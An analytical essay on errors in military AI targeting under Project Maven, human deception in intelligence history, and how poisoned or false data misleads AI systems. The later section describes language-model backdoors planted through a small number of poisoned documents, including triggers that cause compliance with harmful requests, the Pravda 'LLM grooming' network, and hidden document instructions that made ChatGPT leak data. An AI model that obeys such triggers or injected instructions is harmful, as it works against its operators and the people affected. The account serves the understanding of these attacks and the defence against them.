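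Detecting a vehicle is different from deciding whether to attack it, as a raid in Syria illustrates. In October 2019, US special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

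If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike was a false positive because the vehicle was wrongly treated as a threat. A test that scored Maven on finding vehicles would have counted the detection as a success.

### Evidence of improvement

Military AI has become more capable since 2017. In summer 2020, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent the order to fire to a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* calls this the first time American soldiers struck a target an AI program had found. By early 2024, Maven's algorithms were locating rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea during real operations.

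The 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of the software through repeated exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents these exercises as a success for military software development. Repetition is a good reason to expect fewer errors, since each exercise gives engineers new failures to study. After an exercise in October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI targeting, said AI had cut a decision that might have taken five hours to one hour in a simulated fight and had also improved accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The accuracy claim is plausible, but it came from an officer in the programme, and error rates from before and after would make it much stronger.

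Software that is worse than people at finding targets can still reduce the number missed if it makes different errors, a benefit that comparing their accuracy rates leaves out. By Bloomberg's figures, soldiers miss 16% of tanks and Maven misses 40%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss only about 6% (0.40 × 0.16). In practice the benefit would be smaller because snow and camouflage hamper both, and combining their detections would also combine their false positives.

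There is better evidence for the gains in speed. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Manson in April 2026. US Central Command said at the time that it had hit about 12,000 targets in the war with Iran. It also said that AI had cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Manson cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason for the number of targets.

A faster system can have a lower error rate and still cause more errors. If staff prepare 100 targets and 4% are wrong, there are four errors, but if software lets them prepare 1,000 and 1% are wrong, there are ten. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the additional strikes were worth making, which accuracy tests don't measure.

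### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi's study of November 2026 is the most direct public attempt to find out what happened to civilians after Maven was introduced. The Intercept published it with Airwars, whose own version is *Maven's dawn* (2026). According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software should have been better suited to the terrain there than to most.

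Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. The first three rows of the table give the figures from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the last row is derived from them. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes the article's wording for the minimum of 79 deaths.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
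|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. If each strike had been as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The growth in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may still have contributed to the 35 deaths, because one of its purposes was to find more targets, which may partly explain the growth in strikes.

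The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. The proportions correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and at least 31 out of 153. If the risk per strike had stayed the same and strikes were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

Changes to the rules for strikes are a strong alternative explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without AI.

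The counts of civilian deaths are uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 US Africa Command had accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and its totals depend on which strikes it attributes to the United States. Shabibi's combined minimum for his two periods is higher, at 104 in only four years, probably because he included alleged strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility.

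The greatest obstacle is that outsiders do not know which strikes Maven aided, so they cannot tell from the published totals whether those strikes harmed civilians more or less often than the others. Suppose that Maven aided 51 of the 153 later strikes and that 31 of the 153 harmed civilians. If 5 of the harmful strikes were aided by Maven, civilians came to harm in 10% of the aided strikes and 25% of the others, and Maven would appear to reduce harm. If 20 were aided by Maven, the proportions would be 39% and 11%, and Maven would appear to increase it.

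*Maven's dawn* describes the number of AI-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria as classified, which implies that somebody has counted them. But Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a spokesperson said the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. The question arose from Airwars' joint investigation with The Independent into a strike linked to Maven. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military had already accepted that two civilian deaths in the strike were "more likely than not". If the spokesperson was right, declassification would not allow a proper comparison, because the military does not have the necessary records.

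Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but did not offer error rates. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

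### Language models

Maven now combines computer vision with large language models, which can write summaries of reports or propose plans. The language models' errors are harder to count than those of computer vision because one written answer may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong.

Counts of AI errors should separate invented facts from wrong inferences. An invented fact, such as a reference to an intelligence report that does not exist, has no basis in the material the model received. A wrong inference starts from real material and draws a conclusion that does not follow. For example, a model invents a fact if it proposes a mission that depends on a tanker aircraft the force does not have. It makes a wrong inference if the tanker exists but the model wrongly calculates that it carries enough fuel. A reviewer could find the first error by checking a list of aircraft, but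 would have to redo the calculation to find the second.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported in September that AI had produced battle plans faster than people in US Air Force tests, but that some of the plans were wrong. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reported errors; "hallucinations" is the usual term for facts that an AI invents. Judging the AI's error rate would require knowing how many plans it produced, how a plan was judged wrong, and, most importantly, what share of human plans failed the same test, since human staff also write plans that would not work.

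The error rate also depends heavily on whether statements or whole reports are counted. Suppose that a model invents 2% of its statements and that these errors are independent. A report of 40 statements then has a 55% chance of containing at least one invention. The developer could truthfully claim 98% accuracy even though more than half of the reports of this length would contain a false statement.

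Manson told GZERO Media that the US military knows AI is susceptible "to sycophancy, to escalation, to bias and hallucination" but does not yet have sufficient fixes. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, could be especially harmful in intelligence work because a model can support an officer's suspicion without inventing facts, by selecting real details that fit it. If a model agrees 90% of the time when the officer is right and 80% of the time when the officer is wrong, its agreement should raise an officer's confidence from 50% to only 53%. An officer who mistakes that agreement for an independent opinion may become far more certain.

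Some errors fit neither category. A language model that read the old database entry for the Minab school and called the building a Revolutionary Guard facility would have invented nothing, and its inference from the entry would have been sound. A test that only compared the model's answer with its source documents would have marked it correct. To catch the error, testers would have had to check what the building was actually used for.

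## How are human analysts and commanders deceived?

Armed forces regularly try to make their enemies commit errors like the American strike on the school in Minab, although nobody had deceived the planners of that strike. The law of war permits most such ruses. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) gives the classic account of why they work, drawing mainly on psychology experiments. Richards Heuer, who also wrote on analysis for the CIA, conceded that it is hard to prove that a particular historical misjudgement had the same cause as an error in a laboratory.

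### Telling people what they expect to hear

People need more and clearer information to recognise something unexpected than something they expect. Intelligence evidence is usually ambiguous, so an analyst's expectations can strongly influence how they interpret it. Heuer concluded that it is far easier to reinforce an existing belief in the target of a deception than to change it. A target who expects an attack in one place will accept weak signs of it there and explain away better evidence of an attack elsewhere.

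In 1944 the Allies used German expectations to hide where they would cross the English Channel. The Pas-de-Calais offered the shortest crossing, and many German commanders expected the invasion there. Under their deception plan, Bodyguard, the Allies first feigned threats to several places, including Norway and the Balkans, and later focused on making Calais look like the target. Double agents and the radio traffic of an invented army in south-east England supplied the false evidence. After the landings in Normandy on 6 June, the German command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks because it thought the main attack was still to come.

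In *Stratagem*, a study of deception and surprise in twentieth-century wars, Whaley (1969) points out that the Allied deception plan had layers. Bodyguard hid the overall strategy, and two further plans hid the Channel crossing and the details of the Normandy operation. If the Germans saw through one layer, the next could still mislead them. By Whaley's figures, Germany had 59 divisions in the west on the day of the landings and another 46 in the Balkans, Norway and Denmark, where the Allies had none. Deception cannot account for all 46, since Germany also needed troops to hold the countries it occupied.

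It is also hard to say how much the deception added at Calais. The Germans' prior belief made the plan likely to succeed, but because of that belief they might have kept troops there anyway.

A smaller British operation shows how hard such beliefs are to change. British intelligence had turned German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

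### How often deception succeeds

Whaley collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception from 1914 to 1968. His main count covers 67 of them because he added one case too late to include it.

| | Victim surprised | Victim not surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Deception used | 49 | 7 |
| No deception used | 11 | No full count |

Surprise followed deception in 49 of 56 cases, or 88%. Heuer, also citing Whaley, reports that deception succeeded 91% of the time and that 79% of the cases exploited something the victim already believed.

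How Whaley found his cases matters much more than the difference between 88% and 91%. He included an operation only if the histories he read indicated surprise or deception. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalled that only six cases were already labelled as deceptions when he came across them. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to uncover hidden deceptions, but it will find a larger share of the successful ones than of the failed ones. If he missed 20 deceptions that surprised nobody, including them would lower the success rate from 88% to 64%.

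The table also lacks a full count of operations that involved neither deception nor surprise. Whaley described 53 operations of this kind, but only as examples. Without a full count, nobody can calculate how much deception raises the chance of surprise.

He nevertheless called it "irrefutable" that deceivers nearly always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception. His dataset doesn't support so strong a claim, although he had some striking examples. The British were expert deceivers, yet a flimsy German deception campaign kept them worried about an invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it.

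Suspicion can mislead people as badly as trust. Heuer reports that Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans reached the enemy before an attack. The recipients believed all five fabricated sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so they were right once in ten. Ten cases are very few, and historians are more likely to write about a spectacular misjudgement than a correct judgement. Israeli military intelligence made the same mistake in November 1977, when it judged that the Egyptian president's genuine offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an attack.

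### Curveball and the single source

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, which summarises a US commission's 2005 findings, reports that the Germans controlled access to him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The National Security Archive notes that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan and described him as a poor student who had falsely claimed to be a brilliant chemical engineer.

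In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had mobile production facilities. They attributed this to multiple sources, but the conclusion depended almost entirely on one man whom the CIA could not question. Three other human sources had each supplied a single report on the subject. One of them had already been declared a fabricator, and another withdrew his claim a year later.

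Counting one source several times can make a weak case look strong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a weapons programme exists, then receives a report that is three times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. The probability rises to 43%. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 87%. If all three repeat the same informant's claim, it should stay at about 43%, however many agencies endorse them.

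The agencies also disagreed about whose job it was to check him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service saw its role as passing on his reports and left the checking to analysts. The analysts called his account "credible", by which they meant that it was detailed and technically feasible. A minister or general reading that word would naturally assume that somebody had confirmed the source was reliable.

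Some of the supporting evidence turned out to be based on his own story. A CIA memorandum in December 2002 stated that American contractors had replicated the design he described and that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated and concluded that nobody had built a replica, and apparently there were only drawings.

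Evidence against Curveball's account had little effect. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers had used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. When years of searching by UN inspectors turned up no mobile laboratories, the CIA treated this in a memorandum as a sign that they were well hidden. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden weapons before, but years of finding nothing should have weakened the theory, just as the absence of visible weapons should have raised doubts before the Mosul strike. Heuer had warned two decades earlier that once people assume deception, they can make almost any evidence fit.

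No evidence suggests that the Iraqi government sent Curveball. One CIA officer noted that Curveball had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement, and that need is enough of a motive to embellish a story.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In one experiment that Heuer describes, participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The experimenters told some they were doing well and others they were doing badly, regardless of how they were actually doing. The experimenters later explained that the feedback had been meaningless, but both the participants and people who had only watched still tended to believe what it had implied about the participants' ability.

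Heuer's explanation, which he calls somewhat speculative, is that people invent causes to make sense of evidence. A participant who hears that she has done well might credit her understanding of other people, and that explanation still seems plausible after she learns that the score was fake. Similarly, an officer who learns that an agent was working for the enemy may still believe the agent's reports. The officer can even reason, often correctly, that the agent must have passed on some true information to win trust.

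Organisations have the same problem for more mundane reasons. When the Pentagon announced in May 2002 that one of the sources on Iraq's mobile laboratories was a fabricator, it did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Psychological bias may have contributed, but an effective system for recalling reports would have prevented the error whatever the analysts believed.

The Curveball story also survived the invasion of Iraq. In May 2003 the CIA described two captured trailers as probable mobile weapons plants, and Curveball said he recognised components in photographs of them. The American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. A later Los Angeles Times investigation reports that the CIA punished internal critics who had evidence that Curveball had lied, and admitted its error only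 in May 2004. People who expect to be punished for correcting a mistaken claim have a good reason not to correct it, even if they no longer believe the claim.

### Pressure for an early answer

Political leaders and commanders most want an explanation in the first two or three days after an event, when the evidence is weakest. An analyst who has to answer at once relies largely on preconceptions. Once the answer is in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have a reason to defend it. Heuer cites an experiment in which people who first saw a blurred image found it harder to recognise even after it became clearer. He inferred that an analyst who has followed a problem from the beginning may be at a disadvantage compared with someone who first sees it later.

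New information also tends to arrive in pieces that are each too small to change anyone's mind. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before, in what a later review called "assembly line fashion". Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% expectation of war and receives five independent reports, each 1.5 times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Together, the reports should raise that expectation to 46%, but an analyst who dismisses each one as too weak to matter will stay at 10%.

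An enemy can also exploit the pressure to give warnings. It can stage several apparent preparations for an attack, causing false alarms until commanders stop listening.

### Informants with their own enemies

In Afghanistan, some informants tried to get American forces to attack their local rivals. Such a false tip is hard to detect because most of it may be true. The rival lives in the house the informant points out, and may well own a rifle and receive visitors at night. Surveillance can confirm all of this without showing whether he belongs to the Taliban.

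In August 2008, US and Afghan forces raided the village of Azizabad in search of a Taliban commander and called in air strikes. The United Nations found that 90 civilians had died, while an American investigation put the number at 33. Villagers said that a man involved in a local feud had supplied false information, and an Afghan court later sentenced him to death for it. The US military maintained that there had been Taliban fighters in the village.

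A tip, like the acts that operators watched in Kabul, proves little if it was likely even when the suspect was innocent. Suppose an informant would denounce a neighbour 90% of the time if the neighbour were a Taliban commander and 60% of the time if he were only a rival. If analysts had put the chance that the neighbour was a commander at 10%, the accusation should raise it to only about 14%. A cousin who confirms the story may add nothing, because he is on the informant's side of the feud. There appears to be no public figure for the share of Afghan tips that were false.

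### Decoys in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo built fake artillery from logs and old truck wheels, and a fake bridge from plastic sheeting. NATO aircraft usually flew above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, which made it harder for crews to tell decoys from real targets.

The number of real vehicles NATO destroyed is still disputed. The table gives the Pentagon's estimate at the end of the war, NATO's revised assessment that September, and the count in an unpublished US Air Force report that Newsweek revealed in May 2000.

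| | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO, September 1999 | Air Force report, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | About 450 | 389 | 20 |

The lowest figures come from investigators who looked for wrecks on the ground. They would have missed any vehicles that the Yugoslav army had towed away, and it had time to remove some as it withdrew. NATO's assessment also drew on cockpit video and other intelligence, so it could include vehicles that had since disappeared, but it was more likely to include decoys or vehicles that survived a hit. The true number is probably between the two estimates.

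The gap includes near misses, duplicate claims and real vehicles that had been hit before, so it is not a count of decoys. But decoys can help an army even if crews recognise most of them, because each one takes time to examine and some will still be bombed.

### Spotting lies and synthetic media

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, which suggests a general tendency to believe people. Professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else.

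At that level of skill, an impression that somebody is lying is weak evidence. If 10 of 100 statements are lies, a typical judge would call about 40 of the statements lies and be right about roughly 5 of those 40. In most of these experiments, though, participants could judge only by how people looked and sounded. An interrogator who can check a claimed address or compare two accounts has much better evidence.

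People are poor at detecting synthetic media. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, combined 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. The averages were 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. With help such as training or AI support, accuracy rose to about 65%. The studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the software that makes the fakes has improved since. They also tested mostly ordinary participants, so satellite image specialists might do better at spotting forged satellite images.

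### Do the defences work?

Many armed forces grade a report on two scales, one for the reliability of the source and one for the credibility of the information, so a usually reliable source can get a low mark for an unlikely claim. This is better than a single word such as "credible", but Heuer cites experiments suggesting that people tend to reduce such judgements to yes or no. Once they accept a report that has an 80% chance of being accurate, they reason as though it were certain. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports of that quality, all three will be accurate only about half the time.

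Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which he set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists the possible explanations, including deception, and checks every piece of evidence against each one. Evidence that fits all of them equally well does not help the analyst choose between them, however well it fits the explanation the analyst favours. The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

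The reasoning behind the method is sound, but the test results are disappointing. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to analysts newly trained in the method and to others without the training. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Correcting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61%. The problem supplied the hypotheses and involved no enemy, so the method may still help people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. Averaging, however, cannot remove an error that every analyst has taken from the same false report.

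Independent collection addresses that weakness directly, but only if the new information has a different origin, preferably one that the deceiver does not control. More information of the same kind can make matters worse. Heuer reports that it generally makes analysts more confident but not more accurate. He also thought that better sensors had helped with narrow questions but had done little to reveal enemy intentions. Many targeting questions are narrow. A second sensor may be able to show, for example, whether a tank is made of steel or wood.

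Heuer also recommended asking what evidence should be visible if a theory were true, and whether anyone has seen it. People rarely do this unprompted. In one experiment, even experts failed to notice that a diagram of possible faults was missing large parts.

Another option is to give more weight to immediate warning signs. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, and found that in each case officials had discounted signs of an attack because the signs conflicted with long-held assumptions. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had not considered the cases in which officials were right to ignore similar signs. Acting on every warning would also cause many more false alarms.

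When analysts identified a dummy tank or a camouflaged gun, they corrected their map of real forces and then forgot about the fake. Whaley proposed mapping the fakes as well, because an enemy who puts dummy tanks in one valley may be trying to draw attention away from another.

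## How does false or poisoned data mislead an AI system?

An enemy who wants to deceive people usually has to work with beliefs they already hold, but an AI system learns patterns from its training data, so an enemy who can alter that data can teach it new ones.

### Where false data enters

Data reaches a military AI system at four main points.

| Point of entry | What can be false | How far the error spreads | Repair |
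|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Wrong labels, planted examples | Potentially every later decision | Retrain the model |
| Reference database | Old, mistaken or altered entries | Every decision that uses the entry | Correct the entry |
| Live sensor feed | Decoys, camouflage, false position signals | Decisions made while the trick lasts | Check with another kind of sensor |
| Documents that a language model retrieves | Planted or unreliable pages, hidden instructions | Answers that draw on the document | Remove or block the document |

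An enemy can poison the training data and use input deception at the other three points. Information can also be false without an enemy causing it, as the outdated database entry at Minab was.

Poisoning is the hardest of these to undo. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, points out that an operator can block an unreliable website while a model is in use. It argues that once harmful content has shaped the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), only a full and expensive retraining will remove it. That claim is a little too strong, because further training on clean data can weaken a planted behaviour once somebody has noticed the problem.

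Retrieved documents carry an extra risk because a language model may treat text in a document as an instruction. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which instructions hidden in a document led ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account. In an intelligence system, a captured file or a web page could contain similar instructions.

Systems that combine many kinds of data are more useful but also more exposed to false data. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to secret signals intelligence and public information. The account does not identify which data misled the system, and does not suggest that anyone planted them.

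### How poisoned examples shift a decision

Suppose a simple classifier learns to separate civilian from military vehicles by length. The civilian vehicles in its training data average 4 m and the military ones 8 m, so it draws the line at the midpoint, 6 m. An enemy then arranges for a fifth of the examples labelled "civilian" to be 8 m military vehicles. The civilian average becomes

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 m

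and the midpoint moves to (4.8 + 8) / 2 = 6.4 m. Military vehicles between 6 m and 6.4 m long now pass as civilian.

To see how many vehicles that affects, assume that real lengths in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. The rough results for the road in the earlier example, with 100 military vehicles among 10,000, are as follows.

| | Clean data, split at 6 m | Poisoned data, split at 6.4 m |
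|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles missed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 225 of 9,900 | 81 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 99.1% |

The poisoning more than doubles the rate of missed military vehicles, yet accuracy rises because the higher split also stops the system from classifying many civilian vehicles as military. Counting false negatives separately would reveal the change, but only if the test vehicles had correct labels. If testers drew the vehicles from the same poisoned collection, wrong labels would hide some of the errors.

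Real classifiers use many measurements, but wrong labels can shift their boundaries in a similar way. In this example, the attacker needs to falsify a large share of the data to move the split far. If 1% of the "civilian" examples were false, the split would move only to 6.02 m.

### The 250-document study

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples needed to create a backdoor is nearly constant. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

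Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text. The researchers tested whether the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

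The likely reason is that clean data doesn't counteract a backdoor. In the vehicle example, each accurate record of a civilian vehicle pulls the average back towards 4 m. But ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model what should follow the phrase.

Two more experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks, so that the model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

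These results show that small amounts of data can be enough to corrupt a model, but they do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a targeting system. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an operator would notice it. Making a model misjudge one type of vehicle while its other answers stay sensible might take more examples or fewer, but the study did not test this. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the full process that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so ExecutiveGov's statement that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size" goes beyond the evidence.

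*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) fills part of the gap. The researchers trained three models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, then put each through several stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoors survived the clean training. Although the models were small, this is more worrying than a backdoor that produces gibberish, because an agent can act on its output.

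Shifting a model's general preferences seems harder than planting a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested false material planted in public online discussions. When this material made up 0.1% of the training text, the smallest model's preference for the attacker's favoured answer rose from about 55% to 74%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions left about 40% of that effect in the smallest model, but less than 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. When the poisoned share was 0.001%, the initial shift was only three percentage points. Later training can correct a preference because it shows up in ordinary answers, while a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

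### Has the Pravda network shaped chatbot answers?

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence language models at scale. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built for European languages, the network had over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

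The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network might really be aimed at machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language model). Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, points to a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living there, who said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The talk shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the network's operators built it to influence AI.

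Whether the Pravda network has succeeded depends on how its content reaches the model. Chatbots can find its pages when they search the web. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documented links to the network in chatbot answers and in Wikipedia references. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

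Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Almost all the citations came from questions about obscure details that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics with little good information. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

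The criticism of the 33% figure is sound, but the 5% figure doesn't generalize any better. Each is an error rate on one chosen set of questions, and 416 answers to 13 questions contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. The distinction between grooming and data voids is also less clear than it seems, because a propagandist may do best by filling a void. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network with that aim would focus on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything.

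Their explanation is not very reassuring for intelligence work, because an analyst can ask narrow questions on which good sources are scarce, such as which unit passed through a particular village last week.

In the most recent broad test, in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. NPR tested only in English, and language seems to matter. Policy Genome asked chatbots seven questions about Russian claims and found that the answers were more likely to contain propaganda in some languages than in others, according to Euronews (2026).

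There is much weaker evidence that Pravda has changed the models themselves through their training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But each monthly release of the archive holds roughly two billion items, and developers filter it before use.

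DFRLab could not check whether a model had learned the Pravda pages, because the training data of the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, but nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. State propaganda can therefore end up in a model, but its presence in an archive does not show that a model has learned it. Although there is good evidence that Pravda's pages reach some chatbot answers through web search, no one has yet publicly shown that they have altered a model's weights.

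### Decoys, false positions and tyres

On the battlefield, an enemy can often deceive a trained system without touching its training data. A classifier that measures only length will accept an 8 m wooden frame as a military vehicle, although a person standing beside it would see that it is made of wood. A more capable classifier uses more features, but a decoy still has to reproduce only those features. Camouflage works by hiding them. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that small changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer, although the same changes would hardly affect a person's judgement.

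Both sides in Ukraine have used decoys, including inflatable and wooden copies of weapons. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The use of decoys is well established, but the number of missiles is Ukraine's claim. As far as is publicly known, the decoys fooled people watching drone video, not an AI classifier.

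Position signals are easy to falsify because ships broadcast their own positions by radio and tracking services generally repeat them. In June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, about 300 km away. Nobody has publicly proved who created the false tracks. Software that relied on tracking data alone would have reported a provocation that was not happening.

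The tyres on Russian bombers are a more doubtful case. Satellite images from 2023 show car tyres laid over the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official suggested at the time that they were meant to protect against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said instead that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. That effect is plausible because the tyres break up an aircraft's outline, but Russia's purpose remains unconfirmed, and no public test shows that the tyres have made a weapon miss.

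Video of Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows tyres on some of the aircraft the drones struck. The video is not enough to tell whether tyres can mislead an AI system, because human operators steered at least some of the drones, and a person has little trouble recognising a bomber with tyres on it.

There appear to be no published figures from 2025 or 2026 on how often decoys, false signals or camouflage deceive military AI in combat. Armed forces have good reason to keep such results secret, because an enemy would learn from them which tricks work.

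### How good are the defences?

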